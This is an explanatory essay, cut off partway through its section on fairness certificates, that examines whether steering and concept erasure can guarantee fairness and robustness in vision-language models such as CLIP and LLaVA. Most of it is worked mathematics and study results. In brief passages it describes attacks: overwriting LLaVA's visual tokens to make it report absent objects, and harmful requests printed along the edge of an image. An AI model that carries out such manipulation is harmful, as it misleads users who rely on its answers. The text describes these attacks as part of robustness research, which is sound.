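# Whether steering internal representations can guarantee robustness and fairness in multimodal AI

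## Steering, erasure and what a guarantee must specify

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text. People use these models to describe rooms to blind users, help read medical scans and sort job applications. At each layer, the model encodes its input as a list of numbers called a representation. Steering means changing those numbers while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, to change its behavior without retraining. Erasure, a related method, transforms representations so that a specified class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen attribute, such as gender.

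Researchers report that steering and erasure make vision-language models fairer or harder to mislead, and some support their methods with theorems. A guarantee is stronger than a good benchmark score because it means that a property holds for every case in a specified set, or with a specified probability over a specified population. Whether steering can provide such a guarantee depends partly on how the models are built.

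### Two kinds of vision-language model

OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a single vector, its embedding; the other does the same for a piece of text, and both vectors lie in the same space. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

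Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP first scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. For example, an image embedding of (0.6, 0.8) and a caption embedding of (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6.

Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes all N × N similarities between images and captions, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the N true pairs and lower the rest. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion comparisons per step. The trained model can perform classification tasks it was not trained for. For example, a user can embed the phrases "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse"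 and label an image with the phrase whose embedding is closer to the image's.

LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), produces sentences instead of similarity scores. It chains three parts. CLIP's image encoder g turns an image X into a grid of vectors Z = g(X), one for each patch of the image. A projection matrix W then maps these vectors into the language model's word-embedding space, H = WZ. The language model takes these "visual tokens" together with the user's question and generates an answer word by word. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then W and the language model together, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that later models such as Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision keep the same basic design.

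CLIP's decision is a comparison of two embeddings, so editing an embedding has a direct effect on the outcome that can be calculated. In LLaVA, however, an edit to the image features passes through dozens of nonlinear layers before it affects the answer.

### Moving a concept and removing it

The basic steering operation is

h' = h + αv

where h is the representation at some layer, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. The commonest way to find v is to subtract averages. One collects representations from examples that show a concept and from examples that lack it, and takes

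v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples).

If the means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), and steering the representation (1, 4) with α = 0.5 gives (2, 4). A negative α moves the representation in the opposite direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes its vectors from just 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) study models of the LLaVA type. They append two continuations to the same image and question, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, and subtract the resulting representations. Averaging these differences over many inputs gives a fixed vector v. They consider a fixed vector too blunt for some purposes, because the wanted behaviour can depend on the input. For example, a safe model should refuse a request for help with a crime but refer a user who asks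 about savings to an adviser. They therefore train a small network to predict a separate vector for each input.

The choice of examples also matters a good deal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the intervention fixed on three language models and varied only the activations used to compute v. Vectors from the last position of a prompt, just before the model starts its answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average, while vectors averaged over answers that visibly displayed the target behaviour succeeded 20% of the time. The vector found for a concept therefore depends partly on how it is computed.

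A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a representation. Most probes are linear and compute a score w·h + b, where h is the representation, w is a weight vector and b is a bias term. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The weight vector w can also serve as a steering vector.

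Erasure by projection takes a direction v and deletes whatever part of h lies along it:

h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

Projecting out v = (2, 0) turns the representation (3, 4) into (0, 4). Adding αv shifts every input by the same amount, so two inputs that differed along v still differ. Projection makes all inputs equal along v, so it is the natural tool for hiding a protected attribute, a property such as gender or race on which decisions should not depend. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes several variants. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear probe and projects out the direction it found. Mean projection removes the difference between the group averages, and *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes every linear trace of the attribute while changing the representations as little as possible.

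Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits because they rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A researcher inspects which images activate a feature, decides what it stands for, and turns it down or projects it out. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to CLIP with the aim of reducing gender bias when CLIP classifies hair colour in photographs of faces.

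In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) grouped many of these techniques under one name and presented them as a route to "top-down transparency". They start from whole representations, which they first read and then control, whereas other interpretability researchers try to explain a network from its neurons and circuits upwards. In one demonstration, they asked a language model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model made the patient a Black woman in 60% of cases, which fell to 13% after they subtracted a "bias" vector. They had derived the vector from racial stereotypes alone, but it also changed the model's assumptions about gender and occupation, which they took as a sign of a unified internal representation of bias.

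### What robust and fair mean

Robustness covers at least three requirements. The strictest in form is resistance to small adversarial changes. For an image x, the model must give the same answer to x + δ as to x for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A certificate is a computed bound that establishes a guarantee for a particular model or input, and the largest ε for which the guarantee holds is the certified radius. One way to obtain such a radius is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.

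Misleading content in an image can fall far outside any certified radius, even when a person would consider the change small. A name badge with the wrong job title, for example, may completely alter thousands of pixels. In the test set that Parekh and colleagues used for safety, the text question is innocent and the harmful request is printed along the lower edge of the image.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit or test a method and the data it is applied to in use, can also cause problems, even when nobody intends harm. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes, based on earlier experiments, that steering can weaken under reasonable shifts.

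Fairness has its own competing definitions. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of a given decision; with more than two groups, *FairEnc* (2026) takes the highest rate minus the lowest, regardless of anyone's true label. The equalized odds gap compares only people who share the same true label. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) reports it as the larger of two differences, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Suppose a model looks at 100 men and 100 women, of whom 40 in each group are doctors:

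| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors whom the model labels "doctor" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 points |
| Others whom the model labels "doctor" | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1 of 60 (2%) | 5 points |
| Everyone whom the model labels "doctor" | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 15 points |

The demographic parity gap is 15 points and the equalized odds gap is 30 points. A designer could close the first gap by making the model mislabel 15 more women as doctors. The model would then label 40% of each group as doctors, but it would still miss 16 of the 40 women who are doctors.

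Small gaps between groups can also hide frequent unsupported judgments and large relative differences. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for high-stakes decisions, finds average gender gaps of only about two percentage points across its domains, but in its healthcare cases the same models assigned people unsupported roles or statuses 46% of the time. In healthcare cases, one model gave an adverse outcome to 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people, a gap of 0.8 percentage points but a ninefold ratio.

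### The five parts of a guarantee

A blind user enters a hospital room and asks a phone assistant which person is the doctor. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper on steering for fairness, uses a similar example, in which a model that relies on stereotypes picks the man in scrubs and overlooks the woman. A guarantee that the assistant is fair or robust must specify five things.

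A guarantee must specify the property it promises. Equal rates of the label "doctor" would be a poor choice for this user, who needs the assistant to find the doctor, whoever that is. A bound on the equalized odds gap comes closer to what the user needs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a third measure, the stereotype gap, which is the share of answers that follow a stereotype minus the share that go against it. They average its absolute size over occupations because the positive and negative gaps would otherwise cancel to zero for a model that preferred male doctors and male nurses.

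A guarantee must also specify a set of inputs or a population. A theorem in *DSO* shows how narrow this can be. During training, the method gives a reward of −1 to each answer that matches the model's prevailing stereotype for an occupation, and +1 to each answer that does not. If 70% of the answers about doctors follow the stereotype, the average reward is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, which is the stereotype gap with its sign reversed. When a dataset has equally many samples for each occupation, maximising the reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the average gap. This result is correct and useful, but it covers only that dataset and does not imply that training will bring the gap to zero.

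A guarantee must specify whom it protects against, whether that is someone trying to infer an erased attribute or an attacker trying to change the model's output. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images. The attacker may be a partner hospital that already knows the sensitive attribute for some patients and can train any model to infer it for the others. The erasers they study guarantee protection only against linear models, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. A fully fitted logistic probe must score an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that same data, so an auditor who runs this check learns nothing about new patients. A guarantee must also specify what access the attacker has. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, makes LLaVA-1.5 report objects that are not in the picture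 by overwriting its visual tokens. This attack requires a compromised server or adapter, so someone who can only hold a picture up to the camera cannot carry it out.

A guarantee must also state a confidence level, unless it is a proof about every case. If an evaluator shows the assistant 100 female and 100 male doctors and it recognises 90 of each, the observed gap in recognition rates is zero, but a 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −8 to +8 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,700 doctors of each sex, drawn from the rooms where people will use the assistant.

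Finally, the promise may concern the representation or the answer. The user hears only the answer. A common promise about representations is linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor can read an attribute from a representation better than a constant guess. The language model that reads the visual tokens is far from linear, so this promise does not bind it. The distance between what the user wants and what exact linear erasure of gender provides is considerable:

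| | What the blind user needs | What exact linear erasure provides |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Equal chances that the assistant finds a male or a female doctor | Linear guardedness of gender |
| Inputs | The rooms the user will enter | The images to which someone fitted the eraser |
| Readers or attackers | The assistant's own language model, and anyone who puts misleading text in view | Linear predictors |
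| Confidence | A stated probability that the gap stays below a stated size | Certainty on the fitting data, no figure elsewhere |
| Object | The answer | The representation |

### One encoder, many tasks

Working on representations is still worthwhile because a guarantee that held for an encoder's embeddings might serve every task later built on them. Radford and colleagues, for example, tested CLIP on more than 30 existing datasets, covering tasks from reading text in images to recognising actions in video, and LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder unchanged. If an edited embedding Z is statistically independent of gender, then any decision that a later system computes from Z alone is also independent of gender and has a demographic parity gap of zero, even if the encoder's makers did not anticipate that system.

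Edits carry over between models in practice, at least for objects. Bhattacharjee stored a few statistics for each of 73 object classes in CLIP's feature space and used them, without refitting, to insert objects into the visual tokens of three models that share CLIP's encoder but have different language models. The inserted object appeared in 57% to 63% of captions.

Even in theory, making an embedding independent of gender guarantees only demographic parity. Equalized odds requires independence from gender among people with the same true label, and that label depends on the task. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women on a ward are doctors, no classifier that uses only a gender-independent embedding can correctly predict whether each person is a doctor. The guarantee of demographic parity also relies on full independence, which is a much stronger condition than linear guardedness.

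### Finding a concept is not finding all of it

The main reason to doubt that steering can guarantee fairness is that a successful experiment shows only that some direction changes the model's behaviour, whereas a guarantee requires that nothing else in the representation can cause the unwanted behaviour. Zou and colleagues were aware of this gap. They distinguish four kinds of experiment: those that find a correlation, those that manipulate a representation, those that remove it to see whether performance suffers, and those that restore it to see whether performance recovers. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a vector's ability to both detect and control a concept as evidence about how the model represents that concept.

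Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that kind of inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from a well-known result in which probes select 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (small components that move information between words) as the location of truthfulness, and editing those heads makes the model's answers more truthful. The standard edit worked far better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had stood out in probing. Their experiment covers one language model and one trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that geometrically different vectors produced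 indistinguishable behaviour across two models and five traits.

Studies of image models strengthen this doubt. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) traces much of CLIP's gender bias about professions to four attention heads, but the same procedure had weaker and less consistent effects for age, which the encoder seems to store more diffusely. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) examines a classifier that bases its decisions on named concepts scored by CLIP. Deleting the gender-biased concepts and retraining did not make the classifier fairer, and the suspected reason is that the remaining concepts still carried information about gender.

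Bhattacharjee's experiments suggest one such way. Projecting a single direction out of the tokens that cover an object removed the object from 39% of LLaVA's captions, compared with under 1% for a random direction of the same size, so the direction mattered. But writing the average vector of a new object into those tokens made the model name it in only 2% of captions. That rose to 59% when the tokens also varied among themselves as a real object's do. The language model evidently uses this pattern of variation, which an edit to the average leaves in place. Nonlinear probes also use information that linear edits leave behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that they can readily recover a sensitive attribute from text representations after linear erasure. Practitioners have therefore had to choose between linear erasure, which comes with a proof but leaves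 nonlinear traces, and stronger nonlinear methods, which offer little proof that the attribute is gone.

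## Theorems about erasing a protected attribute

The proof behind linear erasure rests on a fact about averages. *LEACE* shows that a representation linearly guards an attribute exactly when every group has the same average representation. For two groups, the condition is

mean of h in group 0 = mean of h in group 1.

Suppose a linear predictor of group membership has a loss that is convex in its score, such as squared error or cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, replacing everyone's score with the average score of their group never raises the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average representation. If both groups have the same average representation, they have the same average score, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ in some direction, a logistic probe can improve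 on a constant guess by shifting its weights slightly in that direction.

"No better than a constant guess" therefore refers only to expected convex loss. The theorem does not cover the percentage of correct guesses, which is not a convex loss.

### Whiten, project, restore

Many edits make the group averages equal. LEACE uses the following one:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

The formula is evaluated from right to left. It first subtracts the overall average μ from h, then multiplies by the whitening matrix W, which transforms the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In these coordinates, P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the group averages. W⁺ converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from h. Two groups have only one such direction, so a 768-dimensional embedding loses one dimension.

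Four people with two-number representations show the effect:

| Group | Before | After LEACE | After plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The group averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. Plain projection sets that coordinate to zero for everyone. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second predicts, since the second has the same average in both groups. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for plain projection. *LEACE* proves that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) achieves guardedness with a smaller average squared change, whichever inner product is used to measure distance.

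### Equal averages, unequal decisions

In the table, the two groups become identical after erasure, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Suppose that h is always 0 in group 0, and is +1 or −1 equally often in group 1. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. The rule "accept if h is above 0.5" still accepts 0% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, and |h| identifies everyone's group without error.

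The gap can be even larger. If group 1 has the value +1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the other 1%, its average is again 0, and the same rule accepts 99% of group 1 and nobody from group 0. So linear guardedness puts no useful limit on the demographic parity gap, even when the decision is a linear score with a cut-off.

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors, but it defines statistical parity as equal average scores across groups. In both examples the average scores are equal, yet an employer who invites everyone scoring above a cut-off still invites the groups at different rates.

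An experiment on real data supports the same conclusion. The researchers encoded short biographies with BERT, a language model, erased gender from the embeddings and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the rate at which the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered slightly to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the improvement in fairness was lost even though gender was still linearly guarded.

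### Classifiers that use erased representations

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines what a later classifier's decisions can reveal about the protected attribute. It covers log-linear models, which include logistic regression and the softmax classifiers at the end of most neural networks. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such model can extract more than a small amount ε of information about the attribute from it.

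If a guarded representation reveals less than ε about gender, a yes-or-no decision based on it provably does too. Guessing gender from the decision amounts to applying a cut-off to the representation and then guessing. If the family of predictors guarded against includes this combined procedure, the procedure cannot reveal ε or more. The argument therefore needs a family of predictors with hard cut-offs, and the theorem covers only "discretized" models, which output one of two fixed probabilities depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. LEACE's guarantee against ordinary logistic regression is not enough. In the example with values 0 and ±1, a cut-off at 0.5 guesses the group correctly 75% of the time if the groups are equally large.

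Ravfogel and colleagues also bound the demographic parity gap. If the two groups are equally large and no linear rule guesses a person's group correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε, then any linear yes-or-no decision has a demographic parity gap of at most 2ε. This is because the decision can itself be used as a guess about the group. If the gap is g, this guess is right with probability 1/2 + g/2, which cannot exceed 1/2 + ε. The example reaches the limit, with ε = 0.25 and a gap of 0.5. Ravfogel and colleagues write the bound as 4ε because they add the gap in "yes" answers to the equal gap in "no" answers.

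This bound is more useful than linear guardedness for assessing decisions, and an auditor can estimate ε from a sample. After researchers used an earlier linear method to erase gender from BERT representations of biographies, their log-linear models guessed gender at most 2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the larger group would. If the groups were equal in size and no linear rule could beat that 2-point margin, the gap between them in any linear yes-or-no decision would be at most 4 points.

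The result applies to CLIP when it chooses between two captions. The length of the image embedding is the same for every caption, so it cannot change which caption is closer. Choosing between "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" is therefore a linear yes-or-no rule. The protection fails when CLIP chooses among three or more captions, because that is a multiclass rule.

The failure appears when group 0 occupies the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square and group 1 occupies (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to zero, so the attribute is linearly guarded. But a four-label classifier whose weight vectors point to the corners outputs each person's corner, which reveals their group. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version and confirm it on the biographies, where softmax classifiers with four to eight labels recovered gender almost completely. They trained these classifiers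 to leak. Ordinary profession classifiers in their two-label tests leaked much less, but a guarantee has to cover the worst classifier in its stated class.

The multiclass result also matters for models that write sentences, because they choose each word with a softmax over their whole vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that linear erasure just before the last layer does not guarantee that the attribute stays out of the output, because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. Researchers had argued that erasure at this point would be enough because the last layer is linear.

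*LEACE* also proposes erasing at every layer, which it calls concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited representations to the second, fits another eraser there, and so on through the last layer. The order matters because a nonlinear layer can turn information that the previous eraser left behind into a difference between averages. For example, a layer that computed |h| would map the values 0 and ±1 to 0 and 1, and the next eraser would remove the resulting difference. Scrubbing information about parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Scrubbing therefore changes what a model can do, but parts of speech are not a protected attribute, and the guarantee still does not cover the final softmax.

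### The limit of perfect erasure

All these counterexamples disappear if the erased representation is statistically independent of the attribute, since then no reader of any kind can recover the attribute from it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive such an edit:

information kept about h ≤ H(h | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original representation h, in bits, that remains once the attribute A is known. If the erased version contains no information about A, then whatever it reveals about h must be new to someone who knows A, so it cannot exceed that remaining uncertainty.

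Suppose there are four equally likely representations, for a male doctor, a male nurse, a female doctor and a female nurse. Identifying one of them takes two bits, and gender accounts for one, so a perfect eraser can keep at most one bit. Merging the two doctors into one representation and the two nurses into another reaches this limit. Merging the male doctor with the female nurse, and the male nurse with the female doctor, also hides gender completely and keeps one bit, but nobody can then tell a doctor from a nurse without already knowing the person's gender. Reaching the limit therefore does not guarantee that the remaining information is usable.

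An eraser can reach the bound when the representations in each group have the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order. Otherwise it has to map some representations randomly. Finding the best random map for a given target distribution is NP-hard, but a fast approximation exists. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible representations is finite and that no representation occurs in more than one group.

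With real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples. Their method left less information about gender in word embeddings, and about religion in GPT-4 text embeddings, than earlier methods with similar utility. The proof guarantees perfect erasure only if the probabilities are correct, so errors in the estimates can leave some information about the attribute in the embeddings.

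### The cost of guarding against nonlinear readers

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) aims to make the representation independent of the attribute without listing every possible representation. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. For a suitably rich set of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. In the example with values 0 and ±1, h has no covariance with the group but h² does, so HSIC is positive even though a linear test detects no dependence.

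Obliviator, the method from Akbari and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It trains a small network to lower the estimated HSIC for the attribute while keeping it high for the task and the original representation. It then realigns the result so that the remaining task information is easier to preserve in the next round. They tested the output with several nonlinear probes and reported the most accurate one. On three text datasets encoded with BERT, these probes scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods and close to chance after Obliviator.

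The amount of useful information lost in erasure varied a good deal. When the method could use task labels, it removed race from short social media texts with little loss of accuracy at predicting their sentiment. Without those labels, it removed more of the useful information. Erasing gender from biographies reduced accuracy at naming the profession more with BERT than with DeepSeek's language model, where the drop was only mild when task labels were available. The researchers conclude that the loss depends partly on how a given model entangles the protected attribute with the useful information.

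The theorem about HSIC applies to every possible probe, but only if the true HSIC is zero. Obliviator lowers an estimate from a finite sample through an optimization that may stop early or get stuck, so the evidence that it worked is that the probes failed to recover the attribute. Probe accuracy can also stay at chance when the embedding reveals a lot about the attribute, because Akbari and colleagues define chance as the accuracy of always naming the larger group. For example, if 90% of people belong to group 0 and an embedding raises someone's probability of belonging to group 1 from 10% to 40%, the best guess is still group 0. The experiments also use only text, so they do not show what would be lost by using the method on images.

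Erasure reduced accuracy more when the data were skewed. In one test, 80% of the "happy" texts and 20% of the "sad" ones were in African-American English, which served as a proxy for race. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC, but the association between race and sentiment also limits accuracy by itself. If the two groups are equally large, this skew means that 80% of one group's texts are happy and 20% of the other's. A prediction independent of race must be "happy" equally often for both groups, so its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%, and its overall accuracy is at most 70%.

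### When the task and the attribute are associated

He and colleagues prove a related conflict for linear erasure. They distinguish global guardedness, which requires equal averages across the whole population, from guardedness within the task, which requires equal averages among people with the same task label. The two cannot both hold if the task and the attribute are associated and the representation keeps any linear information about the task.

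The proof needs only averages. Take again a ward where 60% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors. Suppose a linear score averages 1 among doctors and 0 among everyone else, for men and women alike, so that gender is guarded within each occupation. Then the men's average is 0.6 and the women's is 0.3. Global guardedness requires these to be equal. In general, if the score averages g₁ for people with the task label and g₀ for the others, then

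difference between group averages = β (g₁ − g₀),

where β is the difference between the groups in how common the label is, here 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The product is zero only if β is zero or g₁ equals g₀. If the label is more common in one group, a globally guarded score that hides gender within occupations can no longer separate doctors from others on average.

An eraser could restore global equality by adding 0.3 to every woman's score, bringing both averages to 0.6. But female doctors would then average 1.3 and male doctors 1.0, so gender could be predicted from the score among doctors. Global guardedness is the linear counterpart of demographic parity, and guardedness within the task is the counterpart of equalized odds. The blind user who wants the assistant to recognise male and female doctors equally well wants something closer to equalized odds, and global erasure can move the assistant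 further from it.

More sophisticated global erasers do not avoid this conflict. SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label, keeps the linear task signal and therefore must leave differences within at least one task group. Making the representation fully independent of the attribute does not help either. He et al. prove that if β is not zero, any such representation that is still informative about the task must reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task label.

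When β is zero, such a leak is still possible but no longer inevitable. Suppose occupation and gender are independent fair coin flips, each written as 0 or 1, and the embedding stores only their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The embedding alone is independent of gender, but anyone who also knows the person's occupation can work out the gender with certainty. The second way of merging doctors and nurses above produces exactly this embedding.

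### Auditing erased embeddings

He and colleagues then measured how much linear erasure leaves behind. They fitted LEACE on one set of images, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Their first dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They studied 85 pairs of attributes, treating one as the task and the other as sensitive, with embeddings from CLIP and three other image encoders. The ranges below cover the averages for the four encoders:

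| Who tries to read the attribute after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the images used to fit the eraser | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear attacker, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row holds by construction. The second row shows sampling error. The eraser removes the difference between the averages in its sample, which is not quite the difference in the population. For a strong initial signal, He and colleagues give a rough upper value for what a linear attacker can gain from the remainder:

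AUROC ≈ Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2 n p (1 − p)) ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting images and p the share of them that have the attribute. With 768 dimensions and about 93,000 fitting images, 20% of which have the attribute, the formula gives 0.56, close to the measured value. For a hospital with 11,000 images, 7% of which have the attribute, it would give 0.77. The linear guarantee therefore transfers to new people only when the fitting sample is large compared with the number of dimensions, and rare attributes need more data.

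The third row shows the more serious failure, because more data would not fix it. After LEACE was applied to CLIP embeddings, attackers who also knew the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.900 within task groups, keeping 96% of the advantage over chance that they had on the original embeddings.

The second dataset, 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, resembles the hospital case that motivated the work. The permitted task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without a tube, so β is about 0.77. The main encoder was RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays.

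After LEACE, the embeddings passed two common audits but still revealed tube status among patients with the same diagnosis. In the first audit, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. The second audit compares an attack on the embeddings with a prediction from the diagnosis alone. Knowing only whether a patient has a pneumothorax is enough to predict the tube with an AUROC of 1/2 + β/2, or 0.886. The attack on the erased embeddings reached only 0.804, so they passed this audit too. When the attacker was also given the diagnosis, it could predict tube status among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797).

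| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube status, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube status, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Erasure, which was meant to hide treatment history, also made the linear classifier much worse at diagnosis, lowering its score from 0.907 to 0.731. As the theorem predicts, most of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. The classifier had ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube 95% of the time, and after erasure it did so 61% of the time. For untreated pneumothoraces, the drop was from 89% to 81%. The neural network's score fell little, because LEACE hides the association only from linear classifiers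 and does not remove it.

Another proposed defence, which subtracts from each embedding the part that a regression on the protected attribute predicts, did worse. Under this strong association, a neural network predicted tube status within diagnosis groups better from the altered embeddings than from the originals, by 0.066 to 0.142 across three encoders.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose a variant called task-conditional LEACE. It computes the difference between patients with and without a tube separately for those who have a pneumothorax and those who do not, then removes both directions with the same whiten, project and restore steps. Fitting requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, but the result is a single formula that the hospital can apply to new images without labels. On the fitting data, it guarantees that no linear predictor can predict tube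 status within either diagnosis group. It deliberately preserves what the diagnosis itself reveals about tube status.

On the X-rays, the variant brought the linear diagnosis score back to 0.865 and left about the same leakage within diagnosis groups as LEACE. Someone who audited only the embeddings would wrongly rank the variant as leakier than LEACE, 0.857 against 0.804, because they would count the permitted association as a leak.

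The variant's linear guarantee also weakened on new patients. A logistic attacker scored 0.624 within diagnosis groups after the variant and 0.606 after LEACE. Very few patients have a tube but no pneumothorax, so the variant estimated one of its two directions from only about 100 cases. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that would be released, the attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups with the variant, but 0.564 and 0.530 with LEACE. This comparison separates the conflict that the theorem describes from sampling error.

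One hypothesis that He and colleagues fixed in advance was that the variant would reduce the part of the linear classifier's loss that comes from comparisons across attribute groups. The CelebA results did not confirm it. This loss fell on average from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for twelve tests the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109. Most of the 85 pairs have only weak associations, where the theory predicts little benefit. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the variant removed about two thirds of this loss, while in the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE. This pattern fits the theory, but the breakdown by strength was not a confirmatory test.

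The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of labels, and the researchers had already explored those data before they fixed their hypotheses. The task and the attribute are both binary throughout. The study's intervals account for which patients were in the test set but not for variation from retraining the attackers. The theorem does not depend on any of these limits. The study leaves open how often real tasks have associations strong enough for the choice of target to matter. It also offers no eraser that prevents nonlinear models from recovering the attribute within task groups, and how to do so remains an open question. Statistical certificates are an alternative that leaves the attribute partly readable but bounds the unfairness of every later classifier.

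## Statistical certificates of fairness for any later classifier

An organisation that releases embeddings cannot foresee what others will train on them. One user may build a diagnostic tool, while another may deliberately build a classifier that treats men and women differently. A fairness certificate for a representation is a number T that bounds the demographic parity gap of every classifier anyone could train on it, including one designed to discriminate. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) divides responsibility between a "data producer", who releases and vouches for the representations, and the "data consumers" who use them. Linear guardedness cannot provide such a certificate, because it covers only linear predictors and, even for those, does not limit the gap in their decisions.

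### The worst possible classifier

Suppose that an encoder has only three possible outputs, or cells, and that men and women fall into them as follows:

| Cell | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

A classifier that receives only the cell can do no more than choose which cells to accept. Accepting cell A alone admits 50% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 20 points. Accepting B as well adds 30 points to both rates and leaves the gap unchanged. No rule produces a larger gap, because the most unfair rule accepts exactly those cells where one group is more common than the other:

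largest gap = sum of (share of men − share of women) over the cells where it is positive.

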